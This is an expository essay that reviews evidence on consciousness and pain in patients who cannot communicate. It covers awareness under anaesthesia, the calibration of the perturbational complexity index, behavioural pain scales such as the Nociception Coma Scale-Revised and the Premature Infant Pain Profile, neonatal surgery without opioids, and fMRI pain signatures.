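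*Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* reports a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which 393 of 1,131 patients (34.8%) responded at some point. The pooled rate was 19.7% while patients were being put under and 31.2% during the anaesthesia that followed. *General Anesthesia* cites a lower recent figure of 5%, but only for the moment just after the anaesthetist inserts the breathing tube. The rate was higher in younger patients, and the researchers who reported the 5% figure considered it conservative.

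The patients could evidently hear and understand a request, which would count as a sign of awareness at the bedside. It is less clear what they were experiencing. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* points out that patients in these studies do not move the free hand unprompted to alert anyone. We might expect someone in agony or panic to do so, which is some reason to think that most of them were not in great distress. But an anaesthetic could remove the initiative to signal without removing the distress.

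These results are a problem for any measure that treats stillness as evidence of unconsciousness. Asking patients afterwards doesn't solve it, because they rarely remember being conscious under anaesthesia. Resting EEG can also mislead. *The quantitative EEG in electroencephalogram-based brain monitoring during general anesthesia* reports that a few patients have squeezed a hand on command while the EEG from their forehead showed the pattern of adequate anaesthesia. This may be because monitors in operating theatres record only from the front of the head.

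This doubt applies less to Casali's volunteers. They did not react to gentle shaking, although at least under propofol they were breathing for themselves and could have moved. Some might still have been conscious but cut off from their surroundings, as in a dream, and have forgotten it by the time they woke.

### The objection about people who can report

Researchers set the PCI threshold using people who could say, at the time or on waking, whether they had been conscious. The healthy volunteers who took the local-global test could also report what they had noticed. The patients who need these measures cannot report anything, and their brains are damaged in ways that the brains of most people in the reference groups are not. A threshold that works perfectly in the reference groups might therefore fail in these patients without anyone being able to tell. Casarotto and colleagues acknowledge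 this, describing independent evidence from unresponsive patients as impossible to obtain.

Their reply is to validate the index in people whose reports can confirm the result before applying it to those who cannot report. They also made the calibration group as varied as they could, including people with brain injuries, several kinds of unconsciousness with different causes and, most importantly, people who were conscious but unresponsive. Sarasso, Boly and colleagues (2015), in *Consciousness and Complexity during Unresponsiveness Induced by Propofol, Xenon, and Ketamine*, compared three drugs that left volunteers unresponsive. Complexity was low under propofol and xenon, and nobody described any experience on waking. Under ketamine it was high, and everyone described long, vivid dreams. The index therefore does not simply measure whether someone can respond.

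The minimally conscious patients are further evidence for the threshold, because they could not give reports and were not used to set it, yet nearly all of them scored above it. However, they did show behavioural signs of awareness. Casali proposed a more direct test, measuring the index in vegetative patients who follow commands in a scanner. This would show whether the threshold also holds for people with covert awareness, but only for those able to do the task.

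The defenders' reply is convincing against the idea that the index tracks behaviour, but weaker against the possibility that people have experiences they don't remember. A sleeper or anaesthetised volunteer who had such an experience would have been counted as unconscious in the calibration group. Some philosophers and neuroscientists also think that people can have experiences they cannot report even at the time. If so, no calibration group could include a confirmed example of one.

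Such mistakes would weaken the evidence from low values but not from high ones. If some of the volunteers labelled unconscious were having experiences they later forgot, consciousness would be possible at values below 0.31, and the test would miss more conscious people than researchers think. A value above 0.31 would be no less convincing, because relabelling those volunteers as conscious would not add any unconscious person with a high value. A high PCI in a vegetative patient is therefore good evidence of at least a capacity for consciousness, while a low PCI is much weaker evidence that the patient is unconscious. This asymmetry is an inference from how the researchers set the threshold. It also holds only if injury does not create complex responses in an unconscious brain, which the calibration data cannot confirm.

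### Pleasant or unpleasant

None of these measures shows whether an experience is pleasant or unpleasant. The PCI formula uses only the size of the grid, the share of ones and the number of patterns, so a terrifying ketamine dream and a blissful one could produce the same value. The global response shows at most that someone noticed a change in a series of sounds. Researchers trained the resting measures to match a diagnosis, which does not record how the patient feels.

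## Pain scales for adults and infants who cannot speak

When patients cannot report pain, nurses and doctors mostly look for it in their behavior. They note whether the patient grimaces, groans or pulls away, and add up points on an observational pain scale. Researchers have developed such scales for newborns, people with advanced dementia, intensive-care patients, and people in a vegetative or minimally conscious state.

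### How a pain scale is built

Designers of pain scales start with behaviours that usually accompany pain and assign points to each. The designers of the Nociception Coma Scale, the first pain scale made for patients with disorders of consciousness, drew on existing scales for newborns and people with dementia.

Researchers then need a cut-off, the total score at which a patient counts as responding to pain. They score the same patients with and without a painful stimulus and calculate the sensitivity and specificity of every possible cut-off. A lower cut-off detects more of the responses to pain but also produces more false positives, so they choose the one that best balances sensitivity and specificity.

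Different raters should also give the same patient the same score. *Nurses assessing pain with the Nociception Coma Scale* tested this by having nurses score 30 films of ten patients, each filmed at rest, after a touch and after a painful stimulus. Researchers often report the correlation between raters' scores, which can be misleading. If one nurse always gives exactly one point more than another, their scores correlate perfectly, but with a cut-off of 4 they will disagree about every patient to whom the lower-scoring nurse gives a 3.

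### The Nociception Coma Scale-Revised, item by item

The revised version of the scale has three items, each worth 0 to 3 points, for a total between 0 and 9.

| Points | Motor | Verbal | Facial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No movement, or limp | Silent | No change |
| 1 | Abnormal posturing, such as a stiffened arm | Groan | Reflex mouth movement or startle |
| 2 | Pulls the limb away | Other vocal sound | Grimace |
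| 3 | Locates the painful spot, for example by reaching for it | Intelligible words | Crying |

Chatelle, Majerus and colleagues (2012), in *A sensitive scale to assess nociceptive pain*, tested the scale on 27 vegetative and 37 minimally conscious patients. They watched each patient for a minute, then tapped each shoulder five times, then pressed on the nail of each middle finger with a device that measures force. They kept up the pressure for at least five seconds unless the patient reacted sooner. They observed the patient for ten seconds after each stimulus and counted the better response of the two sides.

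Suppose a rater uses this procedure on a woman in a vegetative state who breathes through a tube in her windpipe. She does nothing during the first minute, then scores 1 point for startling slightly at the taps. When the rater presses her right fingernail, her arm stiffens (1) and she grimaces (2). When the rater presses the left one, she pulls her hand away (2) and grimaces (2). Her lips move but she makes no sound (0). The totals are 3 for the right hand and 4 for the left, so her score is 4, the higher of the two.

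The tube can let air out below the vocal cords, leaving a patient unable to groan. If she had groaned audibly, she would have scored 5. *Can the Nociception Coma Scale - Revised be used in patients with a tracheostomy?* examined this problem. According to a review by Bonin, Lejeune and colleagues (2023), *Assessment and management of pain/nociception in patients with disorders of consciousness*, patients with such a tube had lower verbal and total scores, but a cut-off of 2 worked equally well with and without one.

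The original scale had a fourth, visual item for startling, moving the eyes or fixing them on something. Chatelle and colleagues dropped it because patients did these things almost as often after a tap as after nail pressure. The average visual score rose only from 0.98 after a tap to 1.25 after nail pressure, while the motor score rose from 0.21 to 1.63 and the facial score from 0.25 to 1.43. The visual difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so the item may help a little in detecting pain, but eye movements seem mostly to show that a patient has noticed something.

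Their main statistic for the improvement is that sensitivity at a cut-off of 4 rose from 46% to 73% when they left out the visual item. This cannot be right as it stands, because leaving out an item can never raise a patient's total, so it cannot increase the number of patients who reach the same cut-off. Either they applied the cut-off differently in the two analyses or one of the figures is wrong. The item scores are a better reason for dropping the visual item.

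### Four cut-offs for one scale

Researchers have proposed at least four cut-offs for the revised scale. The last column shows the invented patient's result under each, counting a score at or above the cut-off as positive.

| Cut-off | Patients | What researchers set it against | Score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Minimally conscious | Nail pressure compared with taps | Positive |
| 3 | Vegetative | Nail pressure compared with taps | Positive |
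| 2 | Both | Painful compared with harmless stimuli, in a later study | Positive |
| 5 | Both | Brain metabolism on a PET scan | Negative |

The first two cut-offs come from Chatelle and colleagues, who report a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 95% for minimally conscious patients, and a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 89% for vegetative patients. The later study did not confirm these cut-offs and found one of 2 instead. A patient can score 2 by reflex alone, so Bonin and colleagues treat that score as a sign of nociception rather than felt pain.

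In *Nociception Coma Scale-Revised allows to identify patients*, vegetative patients whose PET scans confirmed the diagnosis all scored below 5. The cut-off of 5 is therefore used instead to identify patients who may have enough brain function to feel pain. Bonin and colleagues warn that this cut-off has low sensitivity, so patients who score lower may still be suffering.

The cut-off can reverse the conclusion about a whole group. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Pain assessment during physiotherapy and noxious stimuli*, scored 93 patients in Shanghai. Under nail pressure, the 33 vegetative patients scored between 3 and 5, averaging about 3.5. All of them would be positive with a cut-off of 2, but most would be negative with a cut-off of 5. During physiotherapy, the average for all 93 patients was only 1.45, and Shen and colleagues concluded that the therapy caused little pain.

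Even a score of 5 is hard to interpret in a single patient. *Nociceptive Response Is a Possible Marker of Evolution* (Cortese, Arcuri and colleagues, 2021) reports weekly scores for 43 vegetative patients. One man scored 5, 5, 5 and 4 over four weeks because he pulled his hand away, made sounds and moved his mouth, but he never showed a behavioural sign of awareness. He may have been covertly aware and in pain, or his brainstem and spinal cord may have produced all these responses. Of the 17 patients who became minimally conscious, 13 had first shown a significant change in their responses to nail pressure. A changing score may therefore be an early sign of recovery, whether or not it reflects pain.

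### Choosing a stimulus that hurts this patient

A patient with no feeling in one hand may not notice a device pressing on a fingernail there, but may be in great pain when, during everyday care, a nurse opens the other hand, which has been clenched for months. Formisano, Aloisi and colleagues (2024), in *Nociception Coma Scale—Revised with Personalized Painful Stimulus Versus Standard Stimulation*, therefore asked relatives, nurses, therapists and doctors to note whatever seemed to cause each patient discomfort. At least two people, including at least one member of staff, had to report a stimulus. For each patient, the researchers then chose the reported stimulus that consistently produced the highest score. This was opening the left hand for eight patients, and straightening a knee, moving a broken arm or pressing on a bedsore for others.

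The study covered 61 patients at seven European rehabilitation centres. Two therapists at each centre scored the patients separately. The personalised stimulus typically produced scores 0.5 to 1.5 points higher than nail pressure did, and the differences were significant in most comparisons at the start and after one month. After three months, when only 38 patients remained, the differences on individual items were no longer significant.

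Formisano and colleagues conclude that the personalised stimulus is more sensitive. Part of the difference follows from the design, because they chose each personalised stimulus for its high scores and compared it with one not chosen this way. They also did not compare it with a limb movement that caused no apparent discomfort, so the false-positive rate is unknown. They had no data on painkillers, which could have reduced responses to either stimulus.

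These gaps matter less to a nurse. If opening a patient's hand reliably makes him grimace, staff can act on that, even if the study does not show how well the scale measures pain. Personalised stimuli also spare patients an extra painful test when the stimulus is a movement that is already part of their care.

### How reviewers rate the scale

D'Agostino, Giannetta and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Properties of Pain Scales in Inpatient Settings*, combined 17 systematic reviews covering 41 pain scales. They rated the Nociception Coma Scale-Revised as sufficient on validity and responsiveness (its ability to detect change), but insufficient on agreement between raters and internal consistency (how closely its items correlate). The evidence on this scale came from five studies with 182 patients, none of whom had a breathing tube through the mouth or nose. They did not include the scale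 among the three they recommended, yet Bonin and colleagues note that it is the only behavioural pain scale in the American Academy of Neurology's guidelines.

D'Agostino and colleagues took their ratings of this scale from a single 2017 review, *Clinimetric properties of the Nociception Coma Scale (-Revised)*. That review had concluded from the same evidence that the scale was valid and useful, but warned that different professions score patients differently. It also found that the same group of researchers had carried out nearly all the studies.

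Poor agreement between raters is a problem because one point can decide whether a patient gets a painkiller. Low internal consistency is less worrying in these patients because a paralysed arm prevents the motor response and a breathing tube prevents the verbal one, so scores on the three items may not correlate even if each item is a good sign of pain.

### Scales for intensive care and dementia

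The Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool has four items, each scored from 0 to 2: facial expression, body movement, muscle tension, and either resistance to the ventilator or, in patients without a breathing tube, vocal sounds. D'Agostino and colleagues report a sensitivity of 74.3% and a specificity of 76.8% across 25 studies with a total of 3,220 intensive-care patients. Among 100 patients of whom half were in pain, the scale would miss about 13 of the 50 in pain and wrongly flag about 12 of the other 50. The studies had a high risk of bias, so these figures may be too high.

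PAINAD (Pain Assessment in Advanced Dementia) has five items, also worth 0 to 2 points each: breathing, vocal sounds, facial expression, body language, and whether the patient can be consoled. In 2011, Jordan and colleagues tested it on people with severe dementia in Britain. It identified most of those in pain, but also many who were distressed for other reasons. Contrada, Morone and colleagues (2026), in *The Meaning of Pain in the Clinical Management of Patients*, make the same criticism of its use in vegetative and minimally conscious patients, and advise against it as the main scale for them. This is a fault in a measure of pain, but it could be an advantage for detecting distress of any kind.

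Neither scale works in a patient who has received a paralysing drug. The patient cannot move their face or body, tense their muscles, moan or resist the ventilator. PAINAD also rates breathing, which the ventilator controls, and consolability, which nobody can judge in an immobile patient. The rater would give a 0 for almost every item, the same as for a comfortable patient. Deep sedation causes a similar problem to varying degrees. Contrada and colleagues point out that it can reduce a patient's behaviour while nociception continues. A scale therefore needs a separate "cannot be scored" result, so that raters do not mistake a lack of behaviour for comfort.

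Some newer scales add signs that do not depend on voluntary muscles. The Brain Injury Nociception Assessment Measure, for example, includes breathing rate and skin temperature among its ten items. But fever, blood loss and many drugs also affect these signs.

### Surgery on infants with little or no anaesthesia

Doctors once interpreted newborns' reactions much as many still interpret those of vegetative patients. In 1941, the psychologist Myrtle McGraw reported on infants' reactions to pinpricks and suggested that the youngest infants' reactions did not involve the cortex. Many doctors came to believe that newborns could not feel pain, or at least would not remember it. A common but poor argument was that newborns' nerves lacked myelin, the fatty sheath that speeds up signals, when some of the fibres that carry pain signals in adults also lack it.

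Anaesthetists also had a practical reason for caution. Strong anaesthetics and opioids can stop a fragile premature baby's breathing or make its blood pressure collapse. Into the 1980s, many anaesthetists therefore gave newborns a paralysing drug and nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic, and sometimes the paralysing drug alone. Anand and Aynsley-Green reviewed published reports of one common heart operation between 1954 and 1983, and found that about three quarters of the newborns had received at most these two drugs.

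One such patient was Jeffrey Lawson, born prematurely in Washington in 1985. Surgeons operated on his heart while he was paralysed but not anaesthetised, and he died some weeks later. His mother, Jill Lawson, learned about the lack of anaesthetic from his medical records and made it public in 1986.

In a trial published in the *Lancet* in 1987, Anand, Sippell and Aynsley-Green studied 16 premature babies who needed a heart operation to close a blood vessel that normally closes after birth. All received nitrous oxide and the paralysing drug curare. Eight, chosen at random, also received fentanyl, a strong opioid.

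All the babies were paralysed, so nobody could have used a behavioural scale. The researchers measured signs of stress with blood tests instead. Adrenaline, noradrenaline, several other hormones, blood sugar and lactate rose much more in the babies who were not given fentanyl. These babies also broke down more muscle protein in the following days and had more circulatory and metabolic complications.

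The trial undermined the main practical argument for withholding opioids, which was that doing so was safer. It did not show that the babies without fentanyl had felt pain, since stress hormones can rise without any feeling. The trial included only 16 babies, but in a second trial in 1992, Anand and Hickey compared deep opioid anaesthesia with a lighter method in 45 newborns having heart surgery. None of the 30 in the opioid group died, compared with 4 of the 15 in the other group.

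Practice changed quickly. In 1987, the American Academy of Pediatrics stated that doctors could give newborns anaesthetics fairly safely, and should not withhold them solely because of a baby's age or the supposed immaturity of its cortex. In Britain, a 1988 survey found that most paediatric anaesthetists believed newborns felt pain, but few gave them opioids after major surgery. By 1995, the great majority gave them. So believing that newborns felt pain had not been enough to change treatment while doctors still thought the treatment dangerous.

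### Scoring pain in premature infants

Bonnie Stevens and colleagues published the Premature Infant Pain Profile in 1996. It has seven items, each scored from 0 to 3. Five measure the baby's reaction in the 30 seconds after a procedure such as a heel prick. Two of these are the rise in heart rate and the fall in blood oxygen, and the other three are how much of the time the baby bulges its brow, how much it squeezes its eyes shut, and how much it deepens the furrow between nose and mouth. The last two items are how premature the baby is and whether it was awake or asleep before the procedure.

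These last two correct for immaturity and sleep. Very premature babies grimace less than full-term babies after the same procedure, and sleeping babies react less than alert ones. Without a correction, the least mature babies would appear to be in the least pain. A baby gets 3 extra points if it was born before 28 weeks of pregnancy, 1 or 2 if born at 28 to 35 weeks, and none if born at 36 weeks or later. Quiet sleep adds another 3 points, and being active and awake adds none.

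The table shows two invented babies who react in exactly the same way.

| Item | Full-term, awake and active | Born at 27 weeks, quietly asleep |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate rises by 16 beats a minute | 2 | 2 |
| Blood oxygen falls by 3 percentage points | 1 | 1 |
| Brow bulges half the time | 2 | 2 |
| Eyes squeeze shut 45% of the time | 2 | 2 |
| Furrow deepens 20% of the time | 1 | 1 |
| Age | 0 | 3 |
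| Sleep or waking | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 8 | 14 |

A total of 6 or less usually counts as little or no pain, and a total above 12 as moderate to severe pain. Of the two babies, only the premature one scores above 12.

In the original version, a sleeping baby born at 27 weeks would score 6 without reacting. A 2014 revision by Stevens and colleagues adds the correction only if the baby reacts. A baby that doesn't react now scores 0, even if it is too weak or immature to respond.

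Both versions assume that a very premature baby feels about as much pain as a full-term one but shows less of it. The premature baby might also feel less, in which case the correction exaggerates its pain. The assumption is sensible if leaving pain untreated is worse than overtreating it, but no measurement of behaviour could confirm it.

COMFORT, another scale for infants and children, is widely used in intensive care. Its eight items are alertness, calmness, breathing, movement, muscle tone, facial tension, heart rate and blood pressure. Each is scored from 1 to 5, for a total of 8 to 40. D'Agostino and colleagues consider COMFORT and its behavioural version among the best-supported scales for children. In one study of 57 children, a version without blood pressure had a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 80%.

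The COMFORT scale combines pain, distress and sedation in one number. This is convenient for a nurse who wants to keep a child settled on a ventilator, but the nurse cannot tell from a low score whether the child is comfortable or is in pain but too sedated to show it.

### Validation without the patient's own report

Researchers validate these scales mainly against the stimulus, other scales or the patient's level of consciousness, none of which measures felt pain.

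In the 2012 study of the Nociception Coma Scale-Revised, a high score after nail pressure counted as a true positive, even if the patient pulled away by reflex and felt nothing. A high score after a tap on the shoulder counted as a false positive, even if the tap hurt, which Chatelle and colleagues acknowledge they could not rule out. The 96% sensitivity in vegetative patients therefore measures how well the scale detects nail pressure, not how well it detects pain.

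Comparing a scale with other scales doesn't establish that it measures pain, because the others score many of the same behaviours. Two scales that both score grimacing would still agree even if grimacing were a poor sign of pain in brain-injured patients.

The link with consciousness comes partly from the scoring. A patient who locates a painful spot or says an intelligible word gets 3 points on the pain scale and also counts as at least minimally conscious on the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised. Chatelle and colleagues used the same response to nail pressure to score the motor items of both scales. Minimally conscious patients were therefore bound to score somewhat higher, whether or not they felt more pain.

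At least one pain scale has been compared with patients' own reports. When Gélinas and colleagues tested the Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool on 105 heart-surgery patients, they also asked the patients about their pain once they were awake, including while they still had a breathing tube. The scale therefore has a calibration group, but none of its members had a severe brain injury, so the comparison may not hold for patients who do. The threshold for the perturbational complexity index has the same weakness.

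Behaviour can also lead observers to underestimate pain. A locked-in patient in severe pain could score low on a scale that depends on movement and speech. In a 2022 survey cited by Bonin and colleagues, 52% of locked-in patients in pain did not tell the clinical team about it.

A few patients who do not respond at the bedside have answered yes-or-no questions in a scanner or by EEG. In principle, researchers could check a pain scale more closely by scoring such a patient during an ordinary care procedure, then asking whether it had hurt. This proposal is an inference from studies of pain scales and of yes-or-no communication, and it would work only with patients who can answer this way. Even a few cases would be informative, because the scales are most uncertain in this group.

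### What a fall in score after a painkiller shows

Defenders of the scales can also argue that if a patient's score falls after a painkiller, the behaviour was presumably due to pain and not to restlessness or habit. For this reason, Contrada and colleagues recommend scoring patients before and after a dose, which they call a "therapeutic trial".

The results so far are mixed. Chatelle, De Val and colleagues (2016), in *Is the Nociception Coma Scale-Revised a Useful Clinical Tool for Managing Pain*, studied 39 patients with fractures, bedsores, spasticity or other likely sources of pain. Patients' scores on the scale during nursing care fell after they were treated for pain. But everyone knew who had received the drug, so raters may have given lower scores because they expected an improvement. There was also no placebo group, and some patients may have been getting better anyway.

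In *Evaluation of the effect of analgesic treatment on signs of nociception-related behaviors*, Bonin, Binda Fossati and colleagues ran a stricter test, giving patients a painkiller on one occasion and a placebo on another. Neither the patients nor the raters knew which was which. Fifteen of the 18 patients showed signs of possible pain during physiotherapy, but the painkiller did not reduce their scores. The drug may not have worked against long-standing spasticity, or the scale may not have detected the improvement. The trial may also have been too small to detect a modest effect.

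Even a clear fall in a pain score would be ambiguous, because sedation can also lower it. High doses of opioids make patients drowsy, and drowsy patients move and grimace less. In the 1999 NOPAIN trial by Anand and colleagues, 67 premature babies on ventilators received morphine, the sedative midazolam or a placebo. Babies on either drug had lower scores on the Premature Infant Pain Profile than babies on the placebo while nurses suctioned their breathing tubes. Midazolam has little or no painkilling effect. It may have made the babies less distressed or only less able to show distress, and the scores cannot distinguish the two.

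Chatelle and colleagues partly addressed this objection in their 2016 study by also recording the Glasgow Coma Scale, a simple measure of responsiveness. They found no difference between scores before and during treatment, which makes heavy sedation unlikely, though the scale is too coarse to rule out mild drowsiness. A painkiller that does not sedate provides a better test. Scores on the Brain Injury Nociception Assessment Measure rose during physiotherapy and fell after paracetamol, which hardly affects alertness.

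Even if sedation is ruled out, a lower pain score after a painkiller does not establish that the patient felt pain, because painkillers can also suppress reflexes. In 1980, Willer and Bussel reported that morphine weakened the leg's withdrawal reflex in patients with severed spinal cords. These patients could not have felt the stimulus to the leg, yet on a pain scale their response to the drug would have looked like relief. A local anaesthetic has the same limitation, since it stops the signal before it reaches either the reflex pathway or the brain. A lower score after a painkiller is therefore good evidence that nociception was driving the behaviour, but only weak evidence that the patient felt pain. We can infer from this clinical evidence that if an emulation became calmer after someone blocked its simulated pain pathways, that would not establish that it had been suffering.

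If a patient grimaced less after a painkiller and also became more responsive, that would be stronger evidence that the drug relieved pain. Sedation should reduce responsiveness, and suppressing a reflex would not obviously improve it, but relieving pain could, because severe pain disrupts sleep and attention. Bonin and colleagues cite a report of improved consciousness after pain treatment in patients with severe spasticity, and note that some patients in the 2016 study also improved. These are isolated observations, and many such patients improve without treatment. A placebo-controlled trial that measured both pain behaviour and responsiveness could show whether the two change together.

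## Brain activity as evidence of pain

Pain scales depend on patients' behaviour, so a paralysed patient in severe pain can score zero. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of pain in the brain. They scan people who can rate how much something hurts, find the pattern of activity that correlates with their ratings, and look for that pattern in patients who cannot communicate. They still disagree about how much of this activity is specific to pain.

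### How a pain signature is trained

The best-known pattern comes from *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain* (Wager, Atlas and colleagues, 2013). They scanned 20 healthy volunteers while heating a patch of each person's left forearm for ten seconds at a time. They used four levels of heat, from a harmless warmth of about 41°C to a clearly painful 47°C, with 12 trials at each. They adjusted the temperatures for each person so that a given level felt about equally strong to everyone.

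They then averaged each volunteer's scans at each level, which gave 80 maps of brain activity, each with a pain rating. A program searched for weights that would turn a map into a score that tracked the rating:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ is the activity in the first small cube of brain tissue and w₁ is that cube's weight. There were far more cubes than maps, a problem Cruse's EEG classifier also had, so Wager and colleagues used only regions that earlier studies had linked to pain. The program also grouped cubes whose activity varied together and dropped the groups that added little.

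The resulting set of weights is the signature. It can distinguish two experiences that activate the same region equally. Suppose a region has two cubes with weights of 1 and −1. If painful heat produces 2 units of activity in the first cube and none in the second, the region adds 2 to the score. If grief produces the reverse pattern, the region subtracts 2, although its average activity is the same.

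To test the method, the researchers trained the program on 19 volunteers, used it to predict the twentieth's ratings, and repeated this for each person. On average, the predictions were off by just under one point on a nine-point scale.

### Accuracy in new people

Three further experiments involved 94 new volunteers. In one, 40 people who had recently been through a breakup and still felt intensely rejected looked at a photograph of their former partner. The last column of the table shows how often the signature correctly identified which of two scans of the same person came from the painful condition.

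| Painful heat compared with | People | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct choice between two scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless warmth | 20 | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Waiting for the heat | 20 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Recalling the heat | 20 | 95% | 94% | 100% |
| Harmless warmth, different scanner | 33 | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Harmless warmth, breakup experiment | 40 | 85% | 78% | 93% |
| Photograph of the former partner | 40 | 85% | 73% | 95% |

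The last column has the best results but is the least useful for an unresponsive patient. A program that has to choose the more painful of two scans will choose one even if the person was in pain during both or neither. To judge whether a patient is in pain, doctors need a fixed threshold. In the first four rows, the researchers used whichever threshold worked best on the same data. In the last two rows, they applied the threshold from the first experiment, and 27% of the people looking at a former partner scored above it.

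In the fourth experiment, 21 volunteers received remifentanil, a strong opioid, in doses meant to relieve pain without sedating them. At the peak dose the signature score fell by 53%, whether or not they knew they were getting the drug. Drowsiness is therefore an unlikely explanation for the fall, though it is hard to rule out when a painkiller lowers a score on a behavioural scale.

Wager and colleagues do not consider the signature ready for clinical use. They expect it to be less accurate in patients and say it could not rule out pain with an unusual basis in the brain. It also works by comparing periods with and without a stimulus, so it is better suited to a brief burst of heat than to a bedsore that hurts all day.

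### How well signatures generalise

The signature has worked well in healthy adults. *Inferring pain experience in infants using quantitative whole-brain functional MRI signatures* (Duff, Moultrie and colleagues, 2020) counts more than 40 independent groups in which it predicted pain, including pain from electric shocks and pressure. *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation* found that it also matches brain activity during pain in the internal organs.

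Comparing one person's pain with another's is harder. *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) analysed six sets of brain scans from 1,046 people in China, South Korea and the United States. When about 400 of them received laser pulses of identical strength, individuals' average pain ratings ranged from 0.8 to 9.9 out of 10. Observers who know only the stimulus can therefore infer little about how much it hurt a particular person.

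Zhang and colleagues trained a new model to predict these individual differences in pain ratings. In 200 people whose data were not used in training, it explained about 24% of the variation in ratings. It also predicted ratings of pain from pressure and from a different heat source, though less well. For heat pain in the Korean group, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.32, or about a tenth of the variation. Wager's signature predicted individual differences in some of the datasets but failed in others, including one with older people and patients with chronic nerve pain.

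That failure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the dataset had only 36 people and Wager's group had built the signature to track changes within one person. But using a fixed threshold for unresponsive patients requires comparing different people. Also, none of the people in the six datasets had been chosen for having a severe brain injury.

An injury might matter less if pain-related information is spread across the brain. When Zhang and colleagues left out one region at a time and retrained their model, its performance hardly changed. But retraining relied on the volunteers' pain ratings, so a doctor could not do the same for a patient who cannot report pain and has lost part of the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain.

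Brain signatures and pain scales also do not measure exactly the same thing. *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain* (2024) found that earlier signatures could not predict how strongly volunteers' faces showed pain. A patient's grimace and brain scan could therefore indicate different levels of pain even if neither measurement is faulty.

### People who feel no pain but have an active "pain matrix"

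Painful stimuli usually activate the thalamus, the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex, and the primary and secondary somatosensory cortices, which process touch. Researchers often call these regions the "pain matrix" and sometimes treat activity there as a sign of pain.

Salomons, Iannetti and colleagues (2016), in *The “Pain Matrix” in Pain-Free Individuals*, tested that assumption in two people born unable to feel pain. A mutation had disabled a sodium channel that pain-sensing nerves need but left touch intact. The researchers pressed a narrow point against the back of the hand 24 times, for a second each time. The two people rated the sensation's strength at 4.6 out of 10 on average, and four ordinary volunteers rated it at 4.4. The volunteers all said it was painful. The two people with the mutation felt no pain, but scans of both showed normal activity throughout the pain matrix.

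With six people, only a very large difference between the groups would have reached significance, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that their brain activity was the same. In Scientific American's *The Battle over Pain in the Brain*, Wager objected that Salomons and colleagues had not isolated the part of the response related to pain. He would have increased the stimulus and compared how activity rose in each group. The study is good evidence that an active pain matrix does not establish pain, but it did not test Wager's signature, because it measured how active whole regions were and did not apply his weighted pattern.

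The leading alternative explanation is salience, the capacity of a stimulus to grab attention. In *A multisensory investigation of the functional significance of the “pain matrix”* (2011), André Mouraux and colleagues compared painful stimuli with touches, sounds and flashes. They concluded that most of the brain's response to a brief painful stimulus reflects its salience and is not specific to pain. A 2008 study by Iannetti and colleagues also supports this explanation. They gave volunteers three identical laser pulses a second apart, and the later pulses hurt as much as the first but produced a much smaller brain wave.

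Salience could also explain part of Wager's results, because painful heat grabs attention more than harmless warmth does. Liang, Su and colleagues (2019) make this criticism in *Spatial Patterns of Brain Activity Preferentially Reflecting Transient Pain and Stimulus Intensity*, and point out that Wager's other comparisons involved pictures or memories instead of a sensation on the skin. They matched painful laser pulses with touches, sounds and flashes that volunteers found equally striking or intense. A program could still tell pain from the other sensations from patterns of brain activity in two separate groups of 14 and 51 people. Other patterns in the same regions reflected only how strong the stimulus was.

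So the scans do contain some information specific to pain, but nobody knows how much of Wager's signature is specific to pain. Researchers also disagree about where that information is. *The parietal operculum preferentially encodes heat pain and not salience* (2019) places it in one area just above the insula, while Liang and colleagues could not assign it to any particular structure. A 2026 review, *From the Pain Matrix to Functional Networks*, still treats it as an open question whether the pain matrix is specific to pain.

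### Pain that does not bother the patient

Even a perfect detector of pain sensations might not detect suffering. In pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain injury, people report pain and can tell a sharp stimulus from a dull one, but the pain does not bother them. Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described the condition in 1928. In 1988, Marcelo Berthier and colleagues reported six patients with damage to the insula who did not pull away from painful stimuli. Some smiled or laughed during the examination. The patients also did not react to threatening gestures, so they may have lost a more general concern about harm to their bodies.

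The philosopher Nikola Grahek took such cases as evidence that the sensation of pain and its unpleasantness are separate components. Another philosopher, Colin Klein, argues that asymbolic patients have lost the capacity to care about their bodies, and that their pain itself may be normal. On either account, someone can have pain without suffering from it. Wager's group trained its signature on ratings of pain intensity, not unpleasantness, so an asymbolic patient could conceivably have a high score, though this is an inference from how the group built the signature.

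The signature could also underestimate pain. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes a patient who had lost much of the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala on both sides. The patient's reports, face, voice, withdrawal movements and bodily reactions all indicated normal or even excessive distress from pain. The signature gives positive weight to parts of the insula and anterior cingulate, so its score for this patient could well be too low.

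Losing the insula seems to remove the unpleasantness of pain in some of these patients but not in others, which is hard to explain if the insula is where pain becomes unpleasant. Other damage or later reorganisation of the brain may explain the difference. A doctor who knows only which of these regions survive therefore cannot tell whether pain would distress a patient who cannot speak.

### Painful stimuli in unresponsive patients

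In 2002, Steven Laureys and colleagues in Liège gave strong electric shocks to a nerve at the wrist in 15 vegetative patients and measured blood flow in the brain with PET. *Disorders of Consciousness*, a review, reports that the shocks activated the midbrain, the thalamus and the primary somatosensory cortex in every patient, but did not activate the secondary somatosensory cortex, which responded in healthy people. The signal evidently reached the cortex but did not spread much further.

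In 2008, Boly and colleagues gave similar shocks to five minimally conscious patients and compared them with 15 vegetative patients and 15 healthy people. The minimally conscious patients showed activity across the pain matrix, much like the healthy group. In *Mindsight*, a review from the Liège group, Guldenmund, Stender and colleagues (2012) take this as evidence that such patients feel pain, but add that no brain activity can prove it.

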